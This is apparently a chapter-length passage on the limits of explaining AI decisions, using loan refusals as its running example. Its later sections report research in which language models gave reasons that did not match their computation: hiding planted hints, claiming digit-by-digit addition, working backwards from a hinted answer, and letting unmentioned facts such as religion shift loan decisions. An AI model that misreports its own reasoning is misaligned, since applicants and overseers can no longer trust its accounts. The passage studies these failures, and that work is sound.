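Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the original model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a precise version of this for explanations that reproduce a model's outputs. Rao measures the complexity of a behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is the behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity, written K. If f is the model, g is the explanation and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then

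if K(g) < K(f) − c, there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be simpler than assumed. The result holds for every kind of model, including those that only answer yes or no.

The theorem is less restrictive than Rudin's remark suggests. K(f) measures the complexity of what a model does, not the size of the model. A neural network with a million weights might have learned exactly the lender's three-fact rule, and one sentence would then explain it perfectly. The theorem also guarantees an error on only one input, which could be a combination of facts that no applicant has.

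Rao proves that, for a given complexity, the best local explanations, which each cover the area around one case, have an average error no larger than that of the best global explanation, since a global explanation can always serve as a local one.

How quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer matters more to a lender. Rao defines ε(k) as the smallest error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve. ε(k) never rises as k grows, but it can stay level for a while. In the loan example, if complexity means the number of facts in the explanation, the best one-fact rule, "approve if income is high", is wrong about one of the eight profiles. The best two-fact rules are also wrong about one, and only the full rule gets all eight right.

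Rao also shows that a lookup table can approximate any model whose output changes smoothly, but the table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten steps per input, a table for three inputs has 1,000 entries and a table for ten inputs has 10 billion. The table's size is only an upper limit on the length of an explanation, since a particular model may have a much shorter one.

### Complete accounts of systems with complex outputs

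In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) study systems such as language models, which can write long answers and may answer a repeated question differently. They argue that four conditions can't all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a fixed computer program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They don't define interpretability and assume only that people can't understand an extremely long text, so a proof that a completely faithful explanation must be that long also proves that it isn't interpretable.

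Measured in bits, their result is

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

where E means the average over inputs X and the outputs Y that really go with them. The other terms are:

- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system gives to the real output. Its inverse, 1/Q(Y|X), is the system's perplexity, which is low when the system performs well.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation of what the system may output for X. L is the most bits that any character needs, so L|e| is roughly the explanation's length in bits.
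- C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X. Its average measures how complex the environment is.
- c is a constant that is the same for every system, input and output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Anyone who knows the probability of every output can give likelier outputs shorter codes. An output with a probability of 1/8, for example, needs a code of about three bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. Suppose a good answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the system gives it a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must contain at least about 580 bits.

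Giving up any one of the four conditions avoids the conflict. A system that only has to repeat its input can have a short and complete explanation. A simple substitute can too, if its users accept worse performance. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They also think regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

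The theorem concerns complete accounts of what a system may output, not the reasons for one decision. The inequality holds for each input separately, but an explanation can meet the definition without giving any reasons. If a system always gives the same answer to a question, for example, quoting that answer counts as a completely faithful explanation.

This also makes the limit weak, because a program can always produce an output by printing it, so C(Y|X) is never much larger than the output. The inequality therefore can't require more than about a page of explanation for a page of text. A loan decision is a single yes or no, so the inequality places no meaningful limit on explanations of refusals. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, which must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. But the minimum length still depends on the length of the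 outputs, not on the size of the system.

Their broader conclusion may still be true of large language models. A model's published weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but even a small model with seven billion weights takes up 28 billion bits after heavy compression. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so the weights would take about seven years to read. Nobody knows whether a much shorter complete account exists. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that none does, because computers generated text poorly until models became very large.

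### When attributions are no better than guesses

Feature attributions are short because they don't try to reproduce the whole model, but people still use them to draw conclusions about how it behaves. For example, a study of cancer trials concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trials' measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues, who cite this study, prove that such conclusions may be no more reliable than guesses.

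The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

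The theorem makes two further assumptions. The inputs must vary continuously, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to include functions made of straight segments, as neural networks are. Suppose a user then wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows near a case, such as whether its score rises or falls with income. However the user interprets the attributions,

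specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Both are calculated for the least favourable model in the class. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than random guessing.

For example, suppose two models score applicants by income alone. One applicant earns €30,000, and the baseline is someone who earns €60,000.

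| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| €35,000 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| €60,000 (the baseline) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Any complete method gives income an attribution of 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 in both models. But a raise of €5,000 would improve the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the case, then changes it elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen value.

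The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's three yes-or-no facts, because such inputs have no distant values where the model could behave differently. SHAP can still mislead on yes-or-no inputs, as in Létoffé and colleagues' example, where a decisive input had a Shapley value of zero. Linear models are also an exception, since the usual methods recover their weights exactly. The slope of the output at the case is a reliable guide to the effect of very small changes, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients still depend on what the model does at the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover counterfactuals or sufficient reasons, because they aren't attributions.

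A guarantee about the least favourable model may be too pessimistic if training rarely produces such models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution can contradict the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets.

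For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks and picked 20 cases. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to test whether raising it would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They also tried to answer the same questions from the attributions alone. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for their local slopes to be informative. They warn that without detailed knowledge of the data and the model, nobody can tell in advance which method will work.

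### Rankings of near-duplicate inputs

Many users turn attributions into a ranking of the most important inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
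- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.

If φⱼ(f) is the overall importance of input j in model f, the theorem assumes that training can produce two models, f and f′, with

φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′).

Suppose the lender's files record both annual income and monthly pay. These are near duplicates, so a model can use either. One training run produces a model that uses annual income. Another, with a different random starting point, produces a model that uses monthly pay and makes almost exactly the same decisions. A faithful ranking puts annual income first for one model and monthly pay first for the other. A stable and complete ranking must have the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. This argument is the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked with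 Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that training can produce pairs of equally accurate models that rank two inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues show that this assumption holds if the two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Swapping the inputs' roles then turns any model that ranks them unequally into an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking.

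When two inputs are similar, such as annual income and monthly pay, one can get more of the credit for a model's predictions. Gradient boosting, a common way to build models from many small trees, trains each tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, so once a tree has used annual income, monthly pay has little left to add. In theory, the input used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 this would be about 5.3 times, but in experiments the ratio was only between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Lasso, a method that drops redundant inputs from a linear model, gives one input all the credit.

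Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of input importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs, SHAP can rank income as the most important input about half the time and the ratio the other half. They conclude that chance determines whether a refusal notice cites income as the main reason.

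That conclusion goes too far. The notice has to describe the model that refused the applicant, and a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete. A different training run might have produced a different reason, but that doesn't make the stated reason false. The theorem is a more serious problem for researchers who want to learn about borrowers in general, and for regulators who expect a lender's explanations to stay the same after retraining.

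As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting ties between interchangeable inputs. They report that this reduces reversals in the ranking to less than 1%. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, but only one of them produced the applicant's refusal. If that model used only monthly pay, a tie between monthly pay and annual income misdescribes it. A lender could avoid most of this problem by treating the two inputs as a single factor called "income", which would be a correct reason whichever of the two the model used.

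### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A particular explanation may be good even if its method has no general guarantee. Researchers check this with three main kinds of indirect test.

The most common test of whether an explanation is faithful is to delete the inputs it names and see whether the output changes. But deletion creates cases unlike any the model saw in training, such as a photograph with grey patches or an applicant with no recorded income. The output may then change because the case is strange rather than because the deleted input mattered.

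A procedure called ROAR is meant to avoid this by removing the inputs from the training data as well and retraining the model. But its results then describe the retrained model rather than the original. If ROAR removed annual income from the lender's data, the new model could use monthly pay instead and be just as accurate. This would wrongly suggest that the original model didn't depend on annual income.

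Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a known cause. For instance, they might add a watermark to the X-rays of sick patients, train a model on those images, and check whether the explanations identify the watermark. If they confirm that the model learned to use the watermark, they have a correct answer to compare the explanations with. But a method that finds an obvious watermark may still miss a subtle cause, or one that matters only in combination with others. The lender's rule has the same limitation. It can expose a method that attributes decisions to an irrelevant payment record, but a method that handles three facts well may fail on 300.

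A third approach is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. This erases everything the model learned, so explanations of its outputs should change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an early study of methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some popular methods produced almost the same picture for the randomised network as for the trained one. Those pictures largely traced the edges of objects, which doesn't require a model. The test can expose a bad method, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good. For example, a method that reported a few arbitrary weights would pass, because its reports would change with the weights.

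Other early research compared the methods with each other. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), found that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same decision, and that practitioners tended to resolve these disagreements by rules of thumb. Such disagreement gives a lender a choice of explanations, though it doesn't by itself show that any method is wrong. Shanklin and colleagues point to research warning that companies can use this freedom to select explanations that are hard to contest. A company can even build a model whose explanations hide what is wrong with its decisions.

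### When the tests disagree

If methods disagree, an obvious solution is to choose the explanation that scores best on a test of faithfulness. But the tests disagree too. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight of them by writing each in the same form: a set of altered cases to compare with the original, a rule for scoring the model's response, and a way of combining the scores. The tests check for three different things:

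- Correspondence: the attributions should predict how much the output changes when the inputs change.
- Dependence: changing the named inputs should change the output.
- Retained support: the named inputs should be enough to keep the output as it was.

An explanation that names income and debt as the reasons for the loan refusal does well on dependence and retained support. SHAP's values for the same refusal do badly on correspondence, because debt gets a value of −0.292 even though changing the debt alone would have moved the output from 0 to 1.

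Shanklin and colleagues took one widely used test from each group and proved that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They then examined a procedure for writing refusal notices, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the difference among the factors, and the notice lists those with the largest shares.

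In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley's formula gives each factor in the pair 2 of the 4 points. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries. The table compares this notice with two others.

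| Reasons named | Points removed by correcting both | Points left if these were the only problems |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Late payments, short history | **7** | 3 |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | 4 |

The notice that names late payments and short history ranks higher on a test of dependence, because correcting both would remove the most points. On a test of retained support, the notice that names late payments and inquiries ranks higher, because those two account for the most points by themselves. Every number in the table is exact, so more careful measurement wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

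Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting any other single factor. Yet if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, a notice based on Shapley's formula would give the applicant no reason to check that record. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution, however, because it misses penalties that apply if either of two factors is bad.

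Some researchers have responded to such conflicts by giving up on the tests. One group, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, called some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that all the tests share the idea that an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is correct. The tests conflict because a bare list such as "late payments, inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on these factors, that they were enough to cause it, or that they contributed the most points. Once someone specifies the claim, a test can show whether it is true.

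An explanation's purpose determines what it should claim. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, since the applicant wants to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, but its published example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that act together.

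This account explains well why the tests disagree, but it gives considerable power to whoever specifies the claim. A lender that chooses the reference profile, the explanation method and the test can pick a combination that makes its preferred explanation score best. Regulators could prevent this by specifying the claim and the reference profile before lenders produce any explanations.

### Putting precise questions to the model

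Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorem about attributions. They recommend defining the question exactly, then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. Running models A and B once each with an income of €35,000 shows which one would give a better result after a raise, even though their attributions were identical.

They also calculate how many runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to an input at all. They assume that the output can't change faster than a known rate L, so a change of size ε can't be confined to an extremely narrow range of inputs. If a user tests n random values within a distance δ of the case, the probability of finding the change is

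1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never gives a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs find the change about 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed to test a model rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a user needs about 20,000 runs to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with a success rate above 90%. By the same calculation, a 20-pixel watermark would take about 200 million runs. The researchers prove that no test can do much better in the worst case, though more efficient tests may exist for models with a simpler structure.

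Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons already follow this approach, since each answers a precise question about the model. Rudin's objection that an explanation may be wrong in an unknown 10% of cases doesn't apply to a statement someone has checked for the case in question.

Her objection is stronger when people don't know what to ask, as with the asthma rule. Applicants can rarely run the model themselves, so they also depend on the lender or a regulator to ask the right questions.

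### Limits that better methods could remove

Faster computers and better software can't remove the limits that the theorems establish. A much simpler account of a model will always be wrong about some input. In a sufficiently flexible model, the same attribution will always be compatible with opposite behaviours. No single ranking of inputs can be faithful to two models that rank them differently. People can avoid these limits only by asking for a more limited explanation, such as an account of a few similar cases, the answer to one question, or a ranking that allows ties.

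Other problems come from current methods. Verifiers are too slow for large networks, but they have become faster. Deletion tests would be more convincing if software could replace the deleted inputs with realistic values. SHAP's sampling errors shrink with more computing time. Regulators could agree on a reference profile without any new mathematics.

It is still an open question, and the one that matters most to lenders, how accurate an explanation can be if it is short enough to read and allowed to make some mistakes. Rao's theorem guarantees only that such an explanation will make at least one mistake, and Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future research. Neither proof rules out a one-page account that correctly predicts a model's decision for 99% of a lender's applicants. Whether such an account exists depends on what the model has learned. No general method can calculate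 Kolmogorov complexity, so a lender can't work out in advance how short a perfect account could be. It has to search for a good one and measure how often it is wrong.

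## Whether language models state the reasons that drive their decisions

A lender can ask a language model why it refused an applicant, just as it would ask a loan officer. The model answers in ordinary sentences and can mention anything in the file, including letters and notes that a points card leaves out. Language models therefore allow the closest comparison with people of any decision-support model, and like people, they can give a sensible-sounding reason that isn't true.

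A language model can give its reasons before it answers, in a chain of thought, or in a self-explanation, which it usually writes afterwards.

### Why the account may differ from the computation

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It chooses each one by turning all the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passing them through many layers of calculation. Suppose a lender's language model reads the file of the applicant with ordinary income, high debt and no missed payments. It writes that the debt is heavy for someone on this income, then refuses the loan. The model calculates its decision from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the decision. But the text also includes the file, so the applicant's name could influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

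If a language model refuses a loan and then explains why, the explanation can't have caused the refusal. The model generates the explanation by continuing the text that contains the applicant's file and the refusal. The explanation may draw on the same information that led to the refusal, or it may only repeat what loan officers usually write in such cases. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people do something similar when they explain their choices.

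Barez and colleagues expect each step in a chain of thought to matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer, and they expect the answer to depend only on the stated steps. They don't expect the chain to describe every internal calculation. They describe models that miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

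### Experiments with planted hints

Early experiments added something to the prompt that would sway a model's answer, then checked whether its stated reasoning mentioned it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers in detail and almost never mentioned the pattern.

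In 2025, Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt as a hint. Models usually gave that answer, and often would have given a different one without the hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

These experiments showed that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but their percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the result also depends on how researchers deliver the hint. Hint tests have also become less useful because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote that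 it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

### Loan decisions that shift with unmentioned facts

More recent research looks for influences that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. They looked for what they call "unverbalized biases", facts that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning seldom cites. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Their procedure is automatic:

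1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and proposes facts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that includes or emphasises the fact and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes its reasoning.
4. A statistical test compares how many decisions flip in each direction.
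5. Another language model reads the reasoning for the flipped decisions. If more than 30% of it cites the fact as a reason, the procedure discards that fact.

The fourth step is necessary because a language model may decide the same application differently if asked again. Decisions that change by chance should change in each direction about equally often, so a clear imbalance suggests that the fact being tested made a difference. The procedure also requires stronger evidence when it tests more facts, since some would otherwise appear to matter by chance.

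Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the debt was too high for the income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio. Neither chain of thought mentioned religion. Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

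The table lists the shifts in loan decisions that passed both the statistical test and the check of the reasoning.

| Fact that raised the approval rate | Models | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal writing | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
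| Minority race or ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Hiring and admissions decisions shifted by similar amounts. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the direction of these effects could partly reflect other features of the applications, such as female names appearing alongside certain occupations.

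To check the procedure, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular facts, either openly or in secret. The procedure flagged 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. In a separate test, the language model that reads the reasoning agreed with human readers 84% of the time.

The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. About a third of the detected effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, and some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended fact. A single flipped decision also proves little, because Claude might have flipped it by chance. The evidence covers how a model treats thousands of applicants, so one applicant can't use it to learn why the model refused their loan.

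The check of the reasoning also counts a fact as cited when the reasoning only dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race or gender, and in loan decisions it wrote that such facts were irrelevant to the finances. If a fact still shifted its decisions, the procedure would not report an unverbalized bias, even though Grok's statement would be false. A false statement is arguably worse than not mentioning the fact. Grok's low count of such biases therefore shows that its reasoning is more open about demographic facts, but does not show that those facts have no effect.

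### How well explanations predict the next decision

An explanation that omits a small influence may still describe most of what drives a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a form of counterfactual simulation. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two facts. In the six datasets of real records, both cases came from the data, to avoid inventing unrealistic people.

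The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw the first case, the answer and the second case, and predicted how the first model would answer the second case. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results of five predictors and calculated

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

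If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. Raw accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Results were similar when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

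The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models did worst.

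Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% came from something other than inconsistent answers.

Mayne and colleagues also found that, in income predictions, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the second person differed in race or sex. This is compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' findings because the two tests detect different things. If an applicant's religion changes the decision in 4 cases out of 100, an explanation that never mentions religion can still lead to the right prediction in the other 96. A high gain therefore shows that explanations convey a model's main criteria, but it is only weak evidence that the model has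 no small biases. A small bias could still affect many people if a lender used the model for every application.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

An explanation might help a predictor only because it contains sensible reasoning about the case, and any competent model could supply that. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

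| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. But another model's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the gain, so an outsider could have supplied most of the useful reasoning. People who chose homes and films had a clearer advantage over their observers in experiments by Morris and colleagues, which used a different measure.

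### What human readers gain

The predictors in these experiments were language models, which may benefit more from an explanation than people do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of only about 5%, while their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

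Language models that did a similar task improved far more with the explanations, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

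This was a small study of an older model, so it doesn't show how much people would gain from the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested. The rise in confidence is still a warning for lenders, because an applicant who reads a fluent explanation may feel much surer of what the lender wants but be hardly better at predicting its next decision.

### When the reasoning text affects the answer

A chain of thought can explain an answer only if the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested for this dependence using problems that a model had already solved correctly. They put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. A wrong final answer usually meant that the error had carried through, while a right one meant that the model had either corrected the error or reached the answer without using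 that step.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model.

| Problems | Solved correctly without interference | Wrong after an error in one step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error differed between rows because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others. They therefore also tried false statements in the school mathematics, where 6.5% of answers were wrong, and changed numbers in harder arithmetic, where 64.5% were wrong. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern. In a third model, trained specifically for reasoning, fewer errors carried through and difficulty made less difference.

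Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reached a similar result without inserting errors. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and had it finish the problem 50 times, to see whether that step had changed the probability of its original answer. Almost all responses to hard competition problems contained at least one step that made a clear difference, but fewer responses to easier problems did.

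They also found that readers can't easily tell which steps matter. In one geometry solution, the model twice noted a possible error and proposed to check for it. One of these steps had no effect on the probability of the final answer, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps by reading the reasoning did better than guessing, but far worse than choosing steps by their measured effects would have done.

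A loan decision based on three facts is closer to the easy problems than to the hard ones, so a language model could probably make it without written reasoning. Any reasoning it does write may therefore contribute little to the decision. Written reasoning is more likely to matter for a long file with conflicting documents, but the decision may also depend on something that reasoning leaves out.

### How accurately a language model reports its own weights

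In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied the psychologists' comparison of stated and estimated weights to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Their co-author Adam Morris also led the study of people choosing homes and films.

They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights. Then they had it make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights it had learned.

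In separate conversations, where the trained GPT-4o couldn't see its earlier choices, the researchers asked it how heavily it would weigh each attribute when choosing for a given character. The weights it reported correlated at 0.54 with the estimated weights. Answers from the original GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained on the choices, correlated at only 0.10 with the same estimated weights, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result.

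The researchers then trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74. The training also improved its reports about preferences it had before the experiment, which suggests that it had learned to do more than recite the invented weights.

The average correlations for people were between 0.57 and 0.86, so GPT-4o did slightly worse than people before the second round of training and fell within their range afterwards. This is a rough comparison because the tasks differed in several ways:

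- People reported their own preferences, whereas GPT-4o reported preferences that researchers had given it for fictional characters.
- People had just made 100 choices and could remember them. GPT-4o had no record of its choices when it reported its weights.
- People considered nine attributes and GPT-4o only five.
- The figures for people average a separate correlation for each person, while the figure for GPT-4o comes from all its weights together.
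- GPT-4o practised reporting with the correct answers, and the people didn't.

Some of these differences favour the model and others favour people, so the figures can't show whether the model or people report more accurately. They do contradict the idea that a language model's account of its own decisions must be a guess. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o could describe how it combined the facts, which people often got wrong when describing their own decisions.

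Training a model to report the reasons for its decisions accurately requires someone to know those reasons first. A lender that has measured how much weight its model gives each factor could publish those measurements, so the training is useful mainly if it carries over to decisions nobody has measured.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained the right answers by experimenting on the model. For example, they removed a hint from a question, recorded whether the answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict the result. The chains of thought in the hint experiments lacked this information. They also trained copies to describe what particular patterns in the activations respond to. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on this task, compared with 70 for a model of similar size from another company. Close relatives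 of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals, not from being the same model.

### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

Researchers can also compare a model's account with what happens inside the network. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network reached one particular answer. Researchers make it in four steps:

1. They train a simpler stand-in for the network's layers. It is made up of "features", each of which responds to a pattern that people can often recognise, such as a number that ends in 5.
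2. They run the network on one prompt and record which features are active.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the final answer.
4. They remove the weak links and interpret the remaining ones.

Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which such a graph contradicted what a model had written. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku relied partly on something like a memorised table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In the other case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation ending in 4, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the result fit.

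Researchers test a graph by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the real network and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. A successful test confirms that link, but the graph as a whole still describes the stand-in, not the real network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that the stand-in calculates in a different form from the network it replaces. This makes it hard to relate a graph to the network's weights, or to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. The premium-card rule had the same weakness, because it matched the lender's model on every file but used a different fact.

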